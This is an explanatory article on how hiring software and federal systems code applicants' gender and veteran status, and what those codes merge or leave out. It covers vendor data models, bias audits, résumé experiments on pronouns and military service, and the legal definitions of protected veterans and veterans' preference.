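# How hiring software encodes gender and veteran status, and what the codes leave out

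## How a hiring system turns a person into coded fields

An applicant tracking system is software that employers use to store and process job applications. It holds résumés, cover letters, interview notes and the outcome of each application. In the United States, it often also holds the applicant's gender, race, veteran status and disability status, each as a short code. Employers ask for these facts largely because of federal rules. Kombo, which connects other software to applicant tracking systems, tells its customers that large US employers collect the answers as statistics for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. Federal contractors have further reporting duties. According to Workable, which makes hiring software, they must still invite applicants to identify themselves as protected veterans.

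A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or veteran status, that discrimination law covers. A category is one of the fixed answers that a form or database allows for an attribute, such as "Female" for gender. A code is the number or short label that stands for a category in the database. If "Male" is 1 and "Female" is 2, the numbers only identify the categories and don't measure an amount.

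A statistical model makes predictions from numerical inputs called features, and an encoding is the rule that turns categories into features. One common encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Federal hiring data in the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Application Metrics for Demographics* have a similar layout, with a separate indicator for every possible answer ("Male", "Female" and so on), but they are used for reporting, not prediction. A proxy is information that stands in for an attribute because the two are correlated. For example, a women's rugby team on a résumé is a proxy for gender, even if the database has no gender field.

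### From the form to the record

Greenhouse, which sells an applicant tracking system, publishes a sample application for developers who build their own application forms. The sample sends Greenhouse the name, email address, résumé text, schools and past jobs of an imaginary applicant, Sammy McSamson, in one message. The same message records gender as 2, race as 4, veteran status as 3 and disability status as 3. A real applicant would normally choose from words on a menu, and the form would send the matching numbers.

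Greenhouse stores the four answers in a separate record called the EEOC object. Each application has at most one. The record contains the application number, the candidate number, the submission time and, for each of the four attributes, a numeric id and a text description. In Greenhouse's examples, gender 1 is "Male", gender 2 is "Female" and veteran status 3 is "I don't wish to answer". Under these codes, McSamson answered "Female" and declined the veteran question. CData, whose software lets other programs query Greenhouse, presents the same record as a table row, with a whole-number column for the gender id and a text column for its description.

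Applicants choose from short lists of answers. For gender, they can pick "Male", "Female" or "Decline To Self Identify". For veteran status, they can identify as one or more kinds of protected veteran, answer "I am not a protected veteran", or choose "I don't wish to answer". Protected veterans are those in the classes listed in US federal contracting law, which don't cover every veteran. The race question has eight possible answers, and the disability question has three.

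In one of Greenhouse's sample records, the veteran status is null, meaning the field is empty. So the database can distinguish a person who chose "I don't wish to answer" from a person who left no answer. An analyst who combines the two as "unknown" can no longer tell whether people are refusing the question or skipping it.

Other vendors collect the same facts in different ways. According to Kombo, some systems have a dedicated feature for these questions, while others, such as Recruitee, email them to some applicants a day later. SAP SuccessFactors has no dedicated feature. In systems like this, an employer may write an ordinary question and mark it confidential, so the answer is hidden from hiring managers only if someone remembers to mark it. In *Question sections*, the job site Indeed instructs developers to keep demographic questions apart from questions about skills and experience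 because the two need different handling.

### Who can read the record

Greenhouse restricts the individual answers to a small group. Its *List EEOC* limits retrieval through the interface that outside programs use to Site Admins (the users with the widest permissions) who also have access to private data and to EEOC reports. Anyone else who makes the same request gets an empty list. In the previous version of the interface, once an administrator had given a key access to the EEOC records, its holder could read all of them, which Greenhouse described as "everything or nothing". Greenhouse's *Harvest V3 API Migration Overview* (2026) told customers to move their custom connections to the new version before August 31, 2026. Its *READ Endpoint Migration Guide* lists "no notable changes" to the EEOC record itself.

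A Site Admin with permission sees a report of the total number of applicants and hires in each category. Greenhouse assures customers that the answers "will never tie directly back to candidates or applications". Taken literally, that conflicts with the record, which contains both an application number and a candidate number. The assurance is probably about the report. If so, the anonymity comes from permissions and from reporting only totals, while the database still links each answer to a person.

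Most recruiters cannot see candidates' gender and veteran codes, but some people in the company can. The hiring system Lever lets its most senior administrators export the answers either in anonymised form or with personally identifiable information, according to Lever's *Using equal employment opportunity (EEO) questions*. Greenhouse has an AI assistant in open beta that answers a recruiter's questions about a single candidate. Greenhouse's *Candidate Insights* warns that the reply may include a self-reported veteran status if the record contains one and the user has permission to see it.

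### Two applicants and the same code

Two invented applicants, Denise and Robin, serve as examples from here on. Denise has spent ten years in the Army Reserve, the US Army's part-time force, and the Army has never mobilised her (called her up for full-time duty). She belongs to none of the legal classes of protected veteran, which a later section sets out. Robin is a civilian who is non-binary, identifying as neither a man nor a woman, and declines to answer the gender question.

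An applicant's codes depend on which questions the employer uses. Besides the federal questionnaire, Greenhouse offers its own question set, which it describes as more inclusive. Applicants can mark "Man", "Non-binary", "Woman" or more than one of these, or describe themselves in their own words. They are also asked whether they are "a veteran or active member of the United States Armed Forces", with no mention of protected classes. Employers legally required to report must still use the federal version.

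| Applicant and attribute | Federal questionnaire | Greenhouse's own question set |
|---|---|---|
| Denise, gender | Female | Woman |
| Denise, veteran status | I am not a protected veteran | Probably "I am a veteran or active member", or a self-description |
| Robin, gender | Decline To Self Identify | Non-binary, or "I don't wish to answer" |
| Robin, veteran status | I am not a protected veteran | No, I am not a veteran or active member |

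Denise served for a decade and Robin never served, but they have the same veteran code on the federal questionnaire. Robin also has the same gender code as every man and woman who preferred not to say. Denise's answer would change again on another vendor's form. The menu in Cornerstone's *Application* settings lists several classes of protected veteran, followed by "I am not a veteran" and "Decline to Specify". Denise fits none of the listed classes, so she must either deny being a veteran or decline to specify.

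Every category leaves out detail, and whether that matters depends on how someone uses the code. An employer could not count its applicants by veteran status if each of them wrote a paragraph about their military career, so the form offers three answers and omits most of what those paragraphs would contain. An employer who only needs to know how many protected veterans applied loses nothing by putting Denise in the same category as Robin. But a recruiter who wants people with military training will pass over a good candidate if they read "not a protected veteran" as "no military service".

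### Four uses of a code

Employers and vendors use such codes in at least four ways: to monitor who applies and who gets hired, to filter searches, to score applicants, and to label groups in an audit of the software. People often confuse these uses, which carry different risks. A code in the database does not show that the employer used it in a decision. That would take other evidence, such as the settings of a search or the list of inputs to a model. An empty field does not show that the attribute played no part, either, since a recruiter can read "Army Reserve" on Denise's résumé without opening any coded record.

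The official purpose of the self-identification questions, the demographic questions that applicants answer voluntarily, is monitoring. Kombo tells its customers that the answers cannot be used in hiring decisions. The federal disability form, as worded in Wayne State University's *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability*, includes a similar promise to applicants that the answer will "not be seen by selecting officials". If the employer keeps that promise, a badly chosen category cannot directly cause Robin to be rejected, but it can hide a pattern of rejections. An employer that turned down every non-binary applicant would see nothing unusual in its figures for men and women, because people like Robin would be in neither group.

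Monitoring also carries a privacy risk. A Site Admin can narrow the federal report by job, hiring stage or reason for rejection, and a total for a job with very few applicants may identify one person. Greenhouse reduces this risk in the report on its own question set by showing "<5" for any category with fewer than five hires.

A search filter selects individual candidates, showing a recruiter only those whose records meet a chosen condition. (Some products use "filter" for something milder. With the TalentWall tool described in Crosschq's *See your EEOC data within the funnel and in the Analytics library*, a user picks a gender or veteran category from Greenhouse's data and sees hiring statistics for it, which is still monitoring.) A search for protected veterans would leave out Denise, and a search for either women or men would leave out Robin. The results don't show the recruiter who is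 missing, so an error in the code can end someone's chances before anyone has read the application. Where candidates have never answered a demographic question, the label behind a filter may be software's guess from a name or profile. Greenhouse's *Our Commitment to Innovation and Ethical AI* rules out such guesses in the company's own products.

A scoring model can use a code as an input, which can shift the result for everyone who shares that code. A model trained on past hiring decisions would then treat Robin like earlier applicants who declined the gender question, whatever their reasons. Vendors commonly say they keep these codes out of scoring. Greenhouse's Talent Matching compares a résumé with skills, experience and job titles that the recruiter has chosen and weighted, then sorts candidates into groups such as "Strong", "Good", "Partial" and "Limited". Greenhouse says the software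 blocks recruiters from adding gender as a criterion and never rejects anyone automatically. ADP (2026), a payroll and personnel company, says its résumé-rating model does not use name, address, race, ethnicity, gender or other protected demographic information.

These descriptions come from the vendors, and they cover the coded fields more fully than they cover proxies. Talent Matching warns the recruiter when a skill might stand in for a protected attribute, and Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* advises employers to prohibit criteria such as school prestige and "culture fit" for the same reason. The recruiter decides whether to act on the warning. The warning also applies only to the criteria, and Denise's ten years of service remain in the résumé text that the software analyses.

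An auditor uses codes after scoring, to sort the results into groups and compare them. This can work even when the model had no access to the codes. The audit firm Warden AI tested Talent Matching on 16,214 samples and counted a "Good" or "Strong" match as a selection. In its *Greenhouse Talent Matching NYC LL 144 Audit Report* (2026), the selection rate, or share of a group selected, was 36.00% for women (3,100 of 8,610) and 35.80% for men (2,722 of 7,604). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.99, above the 0.8 that the auditor treats as acceptable.

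Warden AI took the labels "Female" and "Male" in that audit from a test collection of real résumés whose owners had reported their own sex. It used this collection, rather than the EEOC records of Greenhouse's customers, because it did not have enough historical data on actual candidates. The results therefore show how the software treated the test résumés, not how any particular employer treated its applicants. An audit like this can also miss differences in the treatment of people who have no group in it. Greenhouse lists veteran status among ten protected classes that Warden AI examines in its wider audits, but this report, which follows a New York City law, has results only for sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. If Denise's résumé had been in the collection, she would have been counted among the women, and her service would not have affected the comparison. Robin would have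 had no row in the results for sex.

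## What a gender field records and leaves out

A field labelled "gender" may hold any of five kinds of information. Sex at birth is whether a person was born female or male. Legal sex is the sex on a person's official documents, which some countries allow people to change. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. Pronouns are the words, such as "she" or "they", that a person wants others to use for them. Perceived gender is the gender someone else infers from a person's name, face or voice.

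For most people the five agree, so one field can stand for all of them. They differ for Robin, the non-binary applicant. Suppose Robin was born female, has a passport marked female, and uses "they". A recruiter who sees only the first name may assume Robin is a man. The value "Female" would match Robin's sex at birth and passport, but not their identity or the recruiter's assumption.

A British passport and birth certificate can give different sexes for the same person, as Sullivan (2025) points out in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, a study that the UK government commissioned. Police officers and survey interviewers also sometimes record a person's sex by looking instead of asking, because asking would be rude or might inflame a tense situation. Sullivan considers this lawful if they mark the entry as an observation.

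An employer rarely needs all five facts, and different tasks call for different ones.

| Purpose | Fact needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing how women and men fare in hiring | Sex, as the relevant law defines it |
| Checking how transgender or non-binary applicants fare | Gender identity or transgender status, from a separate question |
| Testing whether recruiters react to names or pronouns | Perceived gender, which an experiment can vary |
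| Writing to or speaking about an applicant | Name and pronouns, and a title if the employer uses one |
| Enrolling a new employee in a pension or insurance plan | Usually the sex on the document that the provider checks |

Benefits providers need to know a person's sex only after that person is hired, so application forms shouldn't ask for it. Employers don't need it to choose a form of address either. Sullivan recommends storing forms of address separately from sex, so that staff can address people as those people wish without changing the data on sex. European courts have begun to limit when a company may require a title.

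### Codes for sex

An international standard has provided common codes for sex since 1977. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022), has four: 0 for not known, 1 for male, 2 for female and 9 for not applicable. The numbers let two computer systems exchange records even if one displays "male" and the other "masculin". They cover only sex, and the 2022 edition added a statement that the standard has no codes for gender identity. The standard also states that coding male as 1 and female as 2 does not imply a ranking.

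Other code lists reverse the order. *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (Bivens, 2016) reports that Facebook's database used 1 for female and 2 for male. *Basic Targeting*, the current instructions for advertisers from Facebook's parent company, Meta, uses 1 for male and 2 for female. A program that copied the numbers between the two systems without converting them would record every woman as male and every man as female. It would probably raise no error, since 1 and 2 are valid in both.

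The codes 1 and 2 mean the same thing in Greenhouse's federal questionnaire as in the international standard, but the questionnaire's third answer, "Decline To Self Identify", has no equivalent in the standard. A company that converts Robin's answer to the international codes has to choose between 0, which records the answer as unknown rather than refused, and 9, whose meaning varies. Celko's *Sex Codes*, a chapter for database designers, explains 9 as the code for a "lawful person", such as a corporation or a government, which has no sex. But the standard's list of national labels gives the Brazilian version of 9 as "nenhuma resposta", or "no answer", so the code could describe Robin in one country and a corporation in another.

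### Declined, unknown, other and empty

As described earlier, Greenhouse records a refusal differently from an empty field. A field may be empty because the applicant skipped the question, the form never asked it, or a transfer between systems lost the answer. "Unknown" means only that the employer lacks the information, whatever the reason. "Other" is an answer from someone whom the listed categories don't fit. Google's *Gender*, a code list from an older version of its advertising software, also separates "unknown" from "unspecified", a default placeholder that doesn't describe anyone.

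Merging these values can mislead employers. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 850 answer "male" or "female", 50 decline, and 100 never see the question because the form is faulty. If the software stores the last two groups together as "unknown", the employer may conclude that 15% of applicants object to the question. Only 50 of the 900 who saw it declined, or 5.6%. The merged figure also hides the fault in the form.

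Merging "other" with "declined" can hide discrimination. Suppose a second employer interviews 30% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants. It also interviews 15 of the 50 applicants who decline the gender question, again 30%, but none of the 10 who answer "other". At a 30% interview rate, chance alone would produce that last result less than 3% of the time. But if the software merges the two groups, the rate for the combined group is 15 interviews for 60 people, or 25%. The impact ratio is 25 divided by 30, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 that Warden AI treated as acceptable in its audit.

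A default value can do more damage than merging categories. If a program fills empty cells with the first menu item, and that item is "male", people who never answered are recorded as men and can't later be distinguished from the men who did answer.

### How Facebook reduced 58 genders to two

Facebook let users choose from dozens of genders but passed only two of them on to other programs. When the site opened in 2004, gender was an optional question on the profile page, with "male" and "female" as the only answers. Because users could leave it blank, the database needed a third value, 0, for "undefined". According to Bivens, a communication researcher at Carleton University in Canada, Facebook later tried several times to remove users who had given neither answer. It also added a compulsory male-or-female question to the sign-up page.

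In February 2014 Facebook introduced a "custom" setting with 56 new gender options, including agender, genderqueer and non-binary. That raised the total from 2 to 58, the figure in the abstract of Bivens's research article, *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed*. Facebook drew up the list with LGBT advocacy organisations, according to the announcement quoted in Language Log's *58 Facebook genders*. A year later, people using the site in US English could type in any label.

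Anyone who chose a custom gender on Facebook also had to pick a pronoun (he, she or they). Bivens looked up users' genders with the Graph API Explorer, a tool for querying Facebook's data, and found that the result depended on the pronoun and not on the custom label. A user who had chosen "gender questioning" and "she" was listed as female, while a user who had chosen "they" had no gender listed. The sign-up page hadn't changed, so in 2016 a new non-binary user still had to claim to be male or female before reaching the custom setting, even though Facebook's terms prohibited false personal information.

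Bivens concludes that the database stored the reduced value as the user's gender. Her queries support a slightly narrower claim, since Facebook must have kept the chosen labels somewhere to display them on profiles. The queries show that a program requesting a user's gender from Facebook received "male", "female" or nothing, which the user had no way of noticing.

She attributes the design to advertisers, who in her view pay for data about men and women. This is an inference about motive, which she supports with Facebook's 2012 share prospectus and its emphasis on "authentic identity". Meta's current instructions are at least consistent with it. They let an advertiser choose males, females or everyone, and list no other gender. (Job advertisements in the United States are subject to separate restrictions.)

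Hiring data can lose detail in the same way. If Robin answers "Non-binary" on Greenhouse's own question set and the employer later copies the record into a payroll system that accepts only male and female, someone has to write a conversion rule. A rule based on pronouns, like Facebook's, would leave Robin's field empty, while one based on passports would record Robin as female. Under either rule, an analyst who saw only the payroll data could not tell that Robin had answered the question.

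### How employers respond to pronouns

The lost answer matters more if employers treat people like Robin differently. *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)* (Eames, 2024), by an economist at the University of Toronto, is the largest experiment designed to test whether they do. Between May and October 2023, Eames and a team of assistants answered each of 3,985 real job postings with two invented résumés. The jobs were in six cities in Washington, Utah and Colorado, and in 15 occupations that mostly need no degree, such as cashier, truck driver and receptionist.

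The two résumés in each pair matched in level of education, amount of relevant experience and the sex implied by the first name. One of them, chosen at random, listed pronouns below the name. Two-thirds of the résumés with pronouns listed "they/them", and the rest listed the "he/him" or "she/her" that matched the name. Eames counted a response as positive if the employer offered an interview or asked the applicant to get in touch.

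| Share of résumés with a positive response | No pronouns | "They/them" | "He/him" or "she/her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 31.3% | 25.8% | 29.4% |
| Male first names | 30.7% | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| Female first names | 31.9% | 26.3% | 29.7% |
| Cities in Democratic-voting areas | 32.1% | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| Cities in Republican-voting areas | 30.5% | 23.3% | 27.5% |

Listing "they/them" reduced positive responses by about 5.5 percentage points. The smaller drop for "he/him" and "she/her" could be due to chance in most analyses. Comparing the two drops, Eames estimates that at least two-thirds of the drop for "they/them" was a reaction to the applicant's non-binary identity, and the rest a reaction to seeing any pronouns on a résumé. Experiments of this kind can mislead if employers find one group's abilities harder to predict. After a correction for this, the estimated drop for "they/them"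 was 5.3 points.

An auditor using a male-or-female field would miss the effect almost completely, because the drop is nearly the same for male and female names. Using only the sex implied by each name, the auditor would calculate from Eames's counts a positive response rate of 28.6% for men and 29.7% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.96. Adding a non-binary category would reveal the gap, but it might still not be large enough to fall below the usual threshold of 0.8. The rate for "they/them" résumés divided by the rate for résumés without pronouns is 0.82 overall and is below the threshold only in the Republican-voting areas, where it is 0.76.

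The result applies to applicants willing to put "they/them" at the top of a résumé when applying for lower-skilled work. All three states ban discrimination based on gender identity, so Eames suspects the national figure is higher. Some employers probably never opened the résumés and so never saw the pronouns, which would also make the estimate too low.

A much bigger experiment found no such penalty. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies, varying several characteristics at once, including race, age and pronouns. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, that gender-neutral pronouns made no statistically significant difference to how often employers responded.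 The results may differ because large companies have more standardised hiring than the employers in Eames's sample, or because reactions to pronouns hardened in the intervening years. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right. It seems safest to conclude that some employers penalise "they/them" applicants, but that the penalty is far from universal.

In the same study, Kline and colleagues found that employers responded to men and women at nearly equal rates overall, but the gap varied considerably between companies, with some favouring men and others women. An analyst who pools the results of many employers can therefore miss discrimination even when the sex code is accurate.

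Perceived sex also affects how employers treat non-binary applicants. Eames (2025) reports in *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring* that employers penalised female-named applicants in male-dominated occupations and male-named applicants in female-dominated ones, whether or not the applicant was non-binary. Applicants who had the "wrong" name for the occupation and listed "they/them" did worst. To detect both penalties, an analyst would need to know which sex the name suggests and, separately, whether the applicant is non-binary. A field that accepts only one of "male", "female" or "non-binary" can't record both facts about Robin.

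### One question or two

Critics argue that two-value gender fields erase people who are neither men nor women. Bivens calls Facebook's conversion a form of "symbolic violence" and connects it to physical attacks on transgender people. She gives reasons to think the two share a cause, but no evidence that database design affects the number of attacks. New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People* makes a more practical complaint, that database designers build their own social norms into fields that other people then have to live with. For example, most databases once allowed marriages only between a man and a woman, and programmers had to rebuild them when US law changed. The hiring evidence gives this argument some support.

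The opposing argument is that adding gender identity to a sex field ruins the data on sex. Sullivan examined more than 500 surveys and questionnaires held in a UK research archive. Only two of the 68 from 2010 to 2014 asked about gender identity in place of sex, compared with 47 of the 70 from 2020 onward. Of those 47, 29 labelled the question "gender". A researcher who compares "women" in the older and newer surveys may be comparing two differently defined groups. Sullivan found the same confusion in administrative software. One data system in Scottish rape crisis centres has a single "gender" field for both victims and alleged perpetrators, with the options male, female, intersex, gender queer and other.

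Sullivan objects to such mixed questions because most people answer with their sex and a few with their identity. A person who answers "gender queer" is missing from the count of women or men. The mixed variable also has the same value as sex for nearly everyone, so a statistical model that includes both variables cannot reliably separate the effect of sex from the effect of identity.

How much this distorts hiring figures depends on the applicants' ages. Eames cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 3.0% of US adults under 30 identified as non-binary, against 0.1% of those aged 50 or over. A mixed question might therefore remove about 30 of every 1,000 young applicants from the totals for women and men, and about one of every 1,000 older applicants. Even the larger loss would seldom change a comparison between women and men. The risk to employers' data on sex is usually small, but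 it grows if many people choose answers outside the two main categories or if the definition changes between years.

Sullivan proposes two questions. The first is "What is your sex?", with the answers "Female" and "Male" and a note that it refers to sex at birth. Employers could let people skip it or choose "prefer not to say". The second, for organisations that would use it, asks whether the person is transgender, with answers that include trans woman, trans man and non-binary. The wording needs testing. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and the UK's statistics regulator later withdrew the results' status as accredited official statistics because of flaws in the question.

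President Trump's Executive Order 14168, signed on January 20, 2025, defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". This matches Sullivan's definition, but the order bars federal forms from asking the second question, about gender identity. Forms that ask for a person's sex must offer those two answers. The order binds federal agencies, not private employers, but it can affect employers through the forms that agencies issue, such as the EEO-1 report on a company's workforce.

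Sullivan's own reasoning counts against that ban. If identity and sex affect people's lives in different ways, researchers need a variable for each, and Sullivan explicitly recommends collecting both. A form that follows the order protects the data on sex, but researchers couldn't use it to detect the penalty that Eames measured. Sullivan, a leading critic of mixed questions, and the critics of two-value fields both want a way to count people like Robin.

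Researchers quoted in University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) warn that wide adoption of the review's proposals could lower the quality of research and threaten the rights of transgender people. Their paper, which Times Higher Education's *Trans research 'at risk' if data collection guidance adopted* (2026) describes as the first peer-reviewed academic response, places the review within a wider effort to erase transgender people from statistics. That reading is harsh, since the review proposes a question for counting transgender people. The concern about rights is stronger when the question about sex at birth appears on a job application. A transgender woman whose colleagues know her only as a woman would have to reveal her sex at birth to a possible employer, give an answer she considers false, or decline to answer. If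 many people in her position decline, the question will no longer produce the accurate data that justified asking it.

More detailed records also carry a risk for the people they are meant to include. Bivens reports the worry that new gender options on Facebook made it easier to monitor groups that already face discrimination. Sullivan advises organisations to consider the size of the dataset and the likely number of transgender people before asking, and to collect only what they intend to use. A company with 40,000 applicants a year could use a separate identity question to check whether it treats non-binary people fairly, but in a company with 40 applicants, the answers would probably only reveal which individual was non-binary.

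## What a veteran status field records and leaves out

Unlike a gender field, which can mix up several facts about a person, a veteran status field has one legal definition, though it differs from the everyday meaning of "veteran". The term "protected veteran" comes from the Vietnam Era Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1974, which forbids federal contractors to discriminate against certain former members of the armed forces and requires contractors to make efforts to recruit them. The government revised the contractor rules in 2026 but kept the duty to ask applicants about veteran status, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*.

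The statute in the U.S. Code's *Veterans' Benefits* lists four classes of veteran. The regulation in the eCFR's *Affirmative Action and Nondiscrimination Obligations of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* defines them.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled veteran | Veterans entitled to disability compensation, and people released from active duty because of a disability connected with their service | None |
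| Recently separated veteran | Veterans who have just left active duty | Three years from discharge |
| Active duty wartime or campaign badge veteran | Veterans who served on active duty during a war, or in a campaign for which the military authorised a badge | Service must fall within the war or campaign |
| Armed Forces service medal veteran | Veterans who took part, on active duty, in an operation for which the military awarded this medal | Service must fall within the operation |

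The third class is much larger than its name suggests, because "during a war" refers to dates, not fighting. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2025) lists the periods that Congress or the president has designated. The Korean period ended on January 31, 1955. The Vietnam period ran from August 5, 1964 to May 7, 1975, with an earlier start for those who served in Vietnam itself. The Persian Gulf War period began on August 2, 1990 and will stay open until Congress ends it by law or the president ends it by proclamation. A clerk who served at a naval base in Virginia from 1995 to 1999 is therefore a wartime veteran.

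While the Gulf War period that began in August 1990 stays open, the classes for recently separated veterans and service medal veterans include nobody who isn't already protected as a wartime veteran. Anyone who left active duty in the past three years must have served after August 1990, and the service medal is awarded for operations since 1992. For now, a veteran is protected if they served on active duty during a war period, earned a campaign badge outside one, or have a service-connected disability.

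The Labor Department's contract compliance office, OFCCP, began to read the wartime class more broadly when it issued new guidance, as the National Law Review's *OFCCP Publishes New FAQs Veterans Infographic* reported. It published a one-page chart for veterans, *Am I a Protected Veteran?*, along with the guidance. The clerk from Virginia could have correctly answered "no" before the change and "yes" after it.

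Applicants can easily misreport whether they are protected veterans. The government's sample form defines a wartime veteran as someone who served "during a war", but does not give the dates. To answer correctly, someone who left a peaceful posting in 2016 has to know that the Persian Gulf War is legally still going on. Some protected veterans probably answer "no" for this reason, and an employer cannot tell from the records which answers are wrong.

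### Who answers "no"

Denise's ten years in the Army Reserve don't count because none of them were active duty. The Social Security Administration's *Title 38 United States Code*, which reprints the legal definitions, describes active duty as "full-time duty in the Armed Forces, other than active duty for training". A reservist's first months of full-time instruction are active duty for training, and weekend drills are "inactive duty training". Denise could have served full-time for half a year without any of it legally counting as active duty.

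A reservist disabled by an injury during a weekend drill can become a veteran, because that period of training then counts as active service. Two members of Denise's unit with the same rank, training and years of service could therefore have different codes if one of them was disabled this way.

If Denise served longer, she could be called a veteran, but her code would stay the same. A law recognises people as veterans after 20 years in the Reserve or National Guard (the part-time forces organised by state), even if the federal government never activated them (Soucy, 2016, *Guard and Reserve members receive 'Veteran' status*). The Congressional Research Service calls this status "honorary" because it brings no veterans' benefits. It doesn't place them in a protected class either, because all four classes depend on active duty or a service-connected disability.

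Several other kinds of people share Denise's answer. The table assumes that none of them has a service-connected disability or a campaign badge.

| Applicant | Protected veteran? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, a civilian | No | Never served |
| Denise, ten years in the Army Reserve | No | Training duty only |
| A mechanic at a US Army base, 1978 to 1982 | No | Served between two war periods |
| A clerk at a US naval base, 1995 to 1999 | Yes | Served in the Persian Gulf War period |
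| A National Guard member who did flood relief under a state governor | No | Usually not active duty in the legal sense |
| A soldier two months before discharge | No | Not yet a veteran |
| A soldier with combat experience and a dishonourable discharge | No | The discharge rules out veteran status |

If applicants resembled the labour force and all answered correctly, fewer than 1% of those answering "no" would be active-duty veterans. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian population 18 years and over* counted 8.16 million veterans in the civilian labour force in November 2026. About 1.04 million of them, or 13%, had served only outside the main wartime periods. Some of these have a disability or a campaign badge and would answer "yes", so 1.04 million is roughly the largest number who could truthfully answer "no" because of when they served. The labour force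 also contained 160 million people who had never been on active duty.

An employer estimating how many of its applicants served on active duty could treat "no" as "never served" with little error, but that assumption would be false for a particular mechanic from the 1978 army. Denise is one of the 160 million. The figures also understate how many people with military training answer "no", because the Bureau counts reservists as veterans only if the military has called them to active duty.

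### What "yes" combines

The regulation requires contractors to ask about veteran status twice. Before a job offer, applicants say only whether they belong to at least one protected class. After an offer, the sample form lets them tick each class that applies, or say that they are protected without naming the class. Greenhouse's questionnaire uses the pre-offer question, so its code for "yes" doesn't record which class an applicant belongs to.

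Neither version records branch of service, rank, military job or length of service. The classes have no minimum length of service, so a person released after three months and a person who retired after 30 years can both answer "yes". A helicopter pilot and a cook can also both answer "yes", as can someone who left the Army in 1991 and someone who left last week.

Veterans differ widely from one another. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation of Veterans* (2026), 34% of all veterans had a service-connected disability in August 2025, compared with 50% of those who had served since September 2001. In this more recent group, 39% had served in Iraq, Afghanistan or both, and over a third were current or former members of the Reserve or National Guard. Disabilities also vary in severity, with official ratings from 0 to 100%. Among disabled veterans in the more recent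 group, 85.1% of those rated below 30% were working or looking for work, compared with 64.7% of those rated at 60% or more.

As with Denise's code, the missing detail does no harm in monitoring. The U.S. Department of Labor explains that contractors must record each year how many protected veterans applied and how many they hired, along with the totals for all applicants. Contractors use these figures to judge whether their recruitment efforts reach veterans. The broad category also protects applicants, because answering "yes" before the offer doesn't reveal whether they are disabled, whereas choosing from a list of separate classes would.

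A manager who wants an experienced helicopter mechanic, by contrast, learns almost nothing from a "yes".

### The codes for preference in federal hiring

The federal government uses more detailed codes when it hires its own staff. Many veterans receive "veterans' preference", an advantage when competing for federal jobs, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) records the kind of preference as a number.

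| Code | Preference | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Anyone not entitled to preference |
| 2 | 5 points | Veterans who qualify through their service |
| 3 | 10 points, disability | Veterans with a service-connected disability, including some holders of the Purple Heart, the medal for those wounded in action |
| 4 | 10 points, compensable | Veterans with a compensable disability rated below 30% |
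| 5 | 10 points, other | Certain spouses, widows, widowers and mothers of veterans |
| 6 | 10 points, compensable, 30% | Veterans with a compensable disability rated at 30% or more |

These codes record more than a yes or no, but what they record is an entitlement. They leave out branch, job and length of service. Their order is also misleading. Code 5 falls between two codes for disabled veterans, but its holder may never have served. Denise would have code 1, while a civilian whose husband died in a war could have code 5.

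Unlike the contractor's code, the preference code is meant to affect who gets the job. When an agency ranks applicants by score, it adds the 5 or 10 points to a qualified applicant's score, according to *Veterans' Preference*, a federal guide. When it sorts applicants into broad quality groups, it puts veterans with a compensable disability of at least 10% at the top of the highest group. The difference between codes 3 and 4 can therefore affect where an applicant is placed, even though both are worth 10 points.

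The two systems also define war differently. For veterans' preference, OPM's *Vet Guide for HR Professionals* defines "war" as only a conflict that Congress declared as a war, most recently the Second World War. Veterans of later conflicts qualify through other rules, such as fixed periods of service or campaign medals. The U.S. Forest Service lists the medals for Lebanon, Grenada and Panama among those that qualify. The naval clerk of 1995 to 1999 has no such medal and served outside the fixed periods, so a federal agency records the clerk's preference as 1, "none", even though a contractor counts the clerk as a protected veteran.

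Reserve training usually doesn't count toward veterans' preference, just as it doesn't under the contractor rules. The US Postal Service's *Types of Veterans' Preference* excludes it for jobs there. But for disabled veterans, OPM's guide counts training in the Reserve or National Guard as active duty, following a 2007 decision by the board that hears federal employees' appeals.

Veteran status can be recorded wrongly when one system converts another's categories. The National Finance Center, which runs payroll for many federal agencies, has separate codes for ranking employees in a layoff. Its *Veterans Preference RIF Table* specifies which preference codes can accompany each layoff code. Layoff code 2, "Employee is a veteran", can accompany preference codes 2 to 5, so the software would accept a veteran's widow as a veteran. The code "Non Veteran (Retention Rights)" fits her better, but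 someone has to choose it. An employee with preference code 1, such as the naval clerk, can be given only one of layoff codes 1 to 5, the one for non-veterans. The clerk served in the Navy for four years but is classed as a non-veteran because the layoff code treats the preference code, which records an entitlement, as a record of service.

### How employers treat military experience

Employers usually learn about military service from the résumé, where they can see what the person did. The sociologist Meredith Kleykamp tested employers' reactions in *A Great Place to Start?* (2009). She answered real US job advertisements with résumés from invented applicants, varying their race or ethnicity and whether their experience was military or civilian. Some of the veterans had held military jobs with skills that transfer to civilian work, while others had served in combat units.

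Employers preferred black veterans with transferable skills to black applicants who had never served. Veterans from combat units had no advantage, whatever their race or ethnicity. The effect of service therefore depended on both the military job and the veteran's race or ethnicity.

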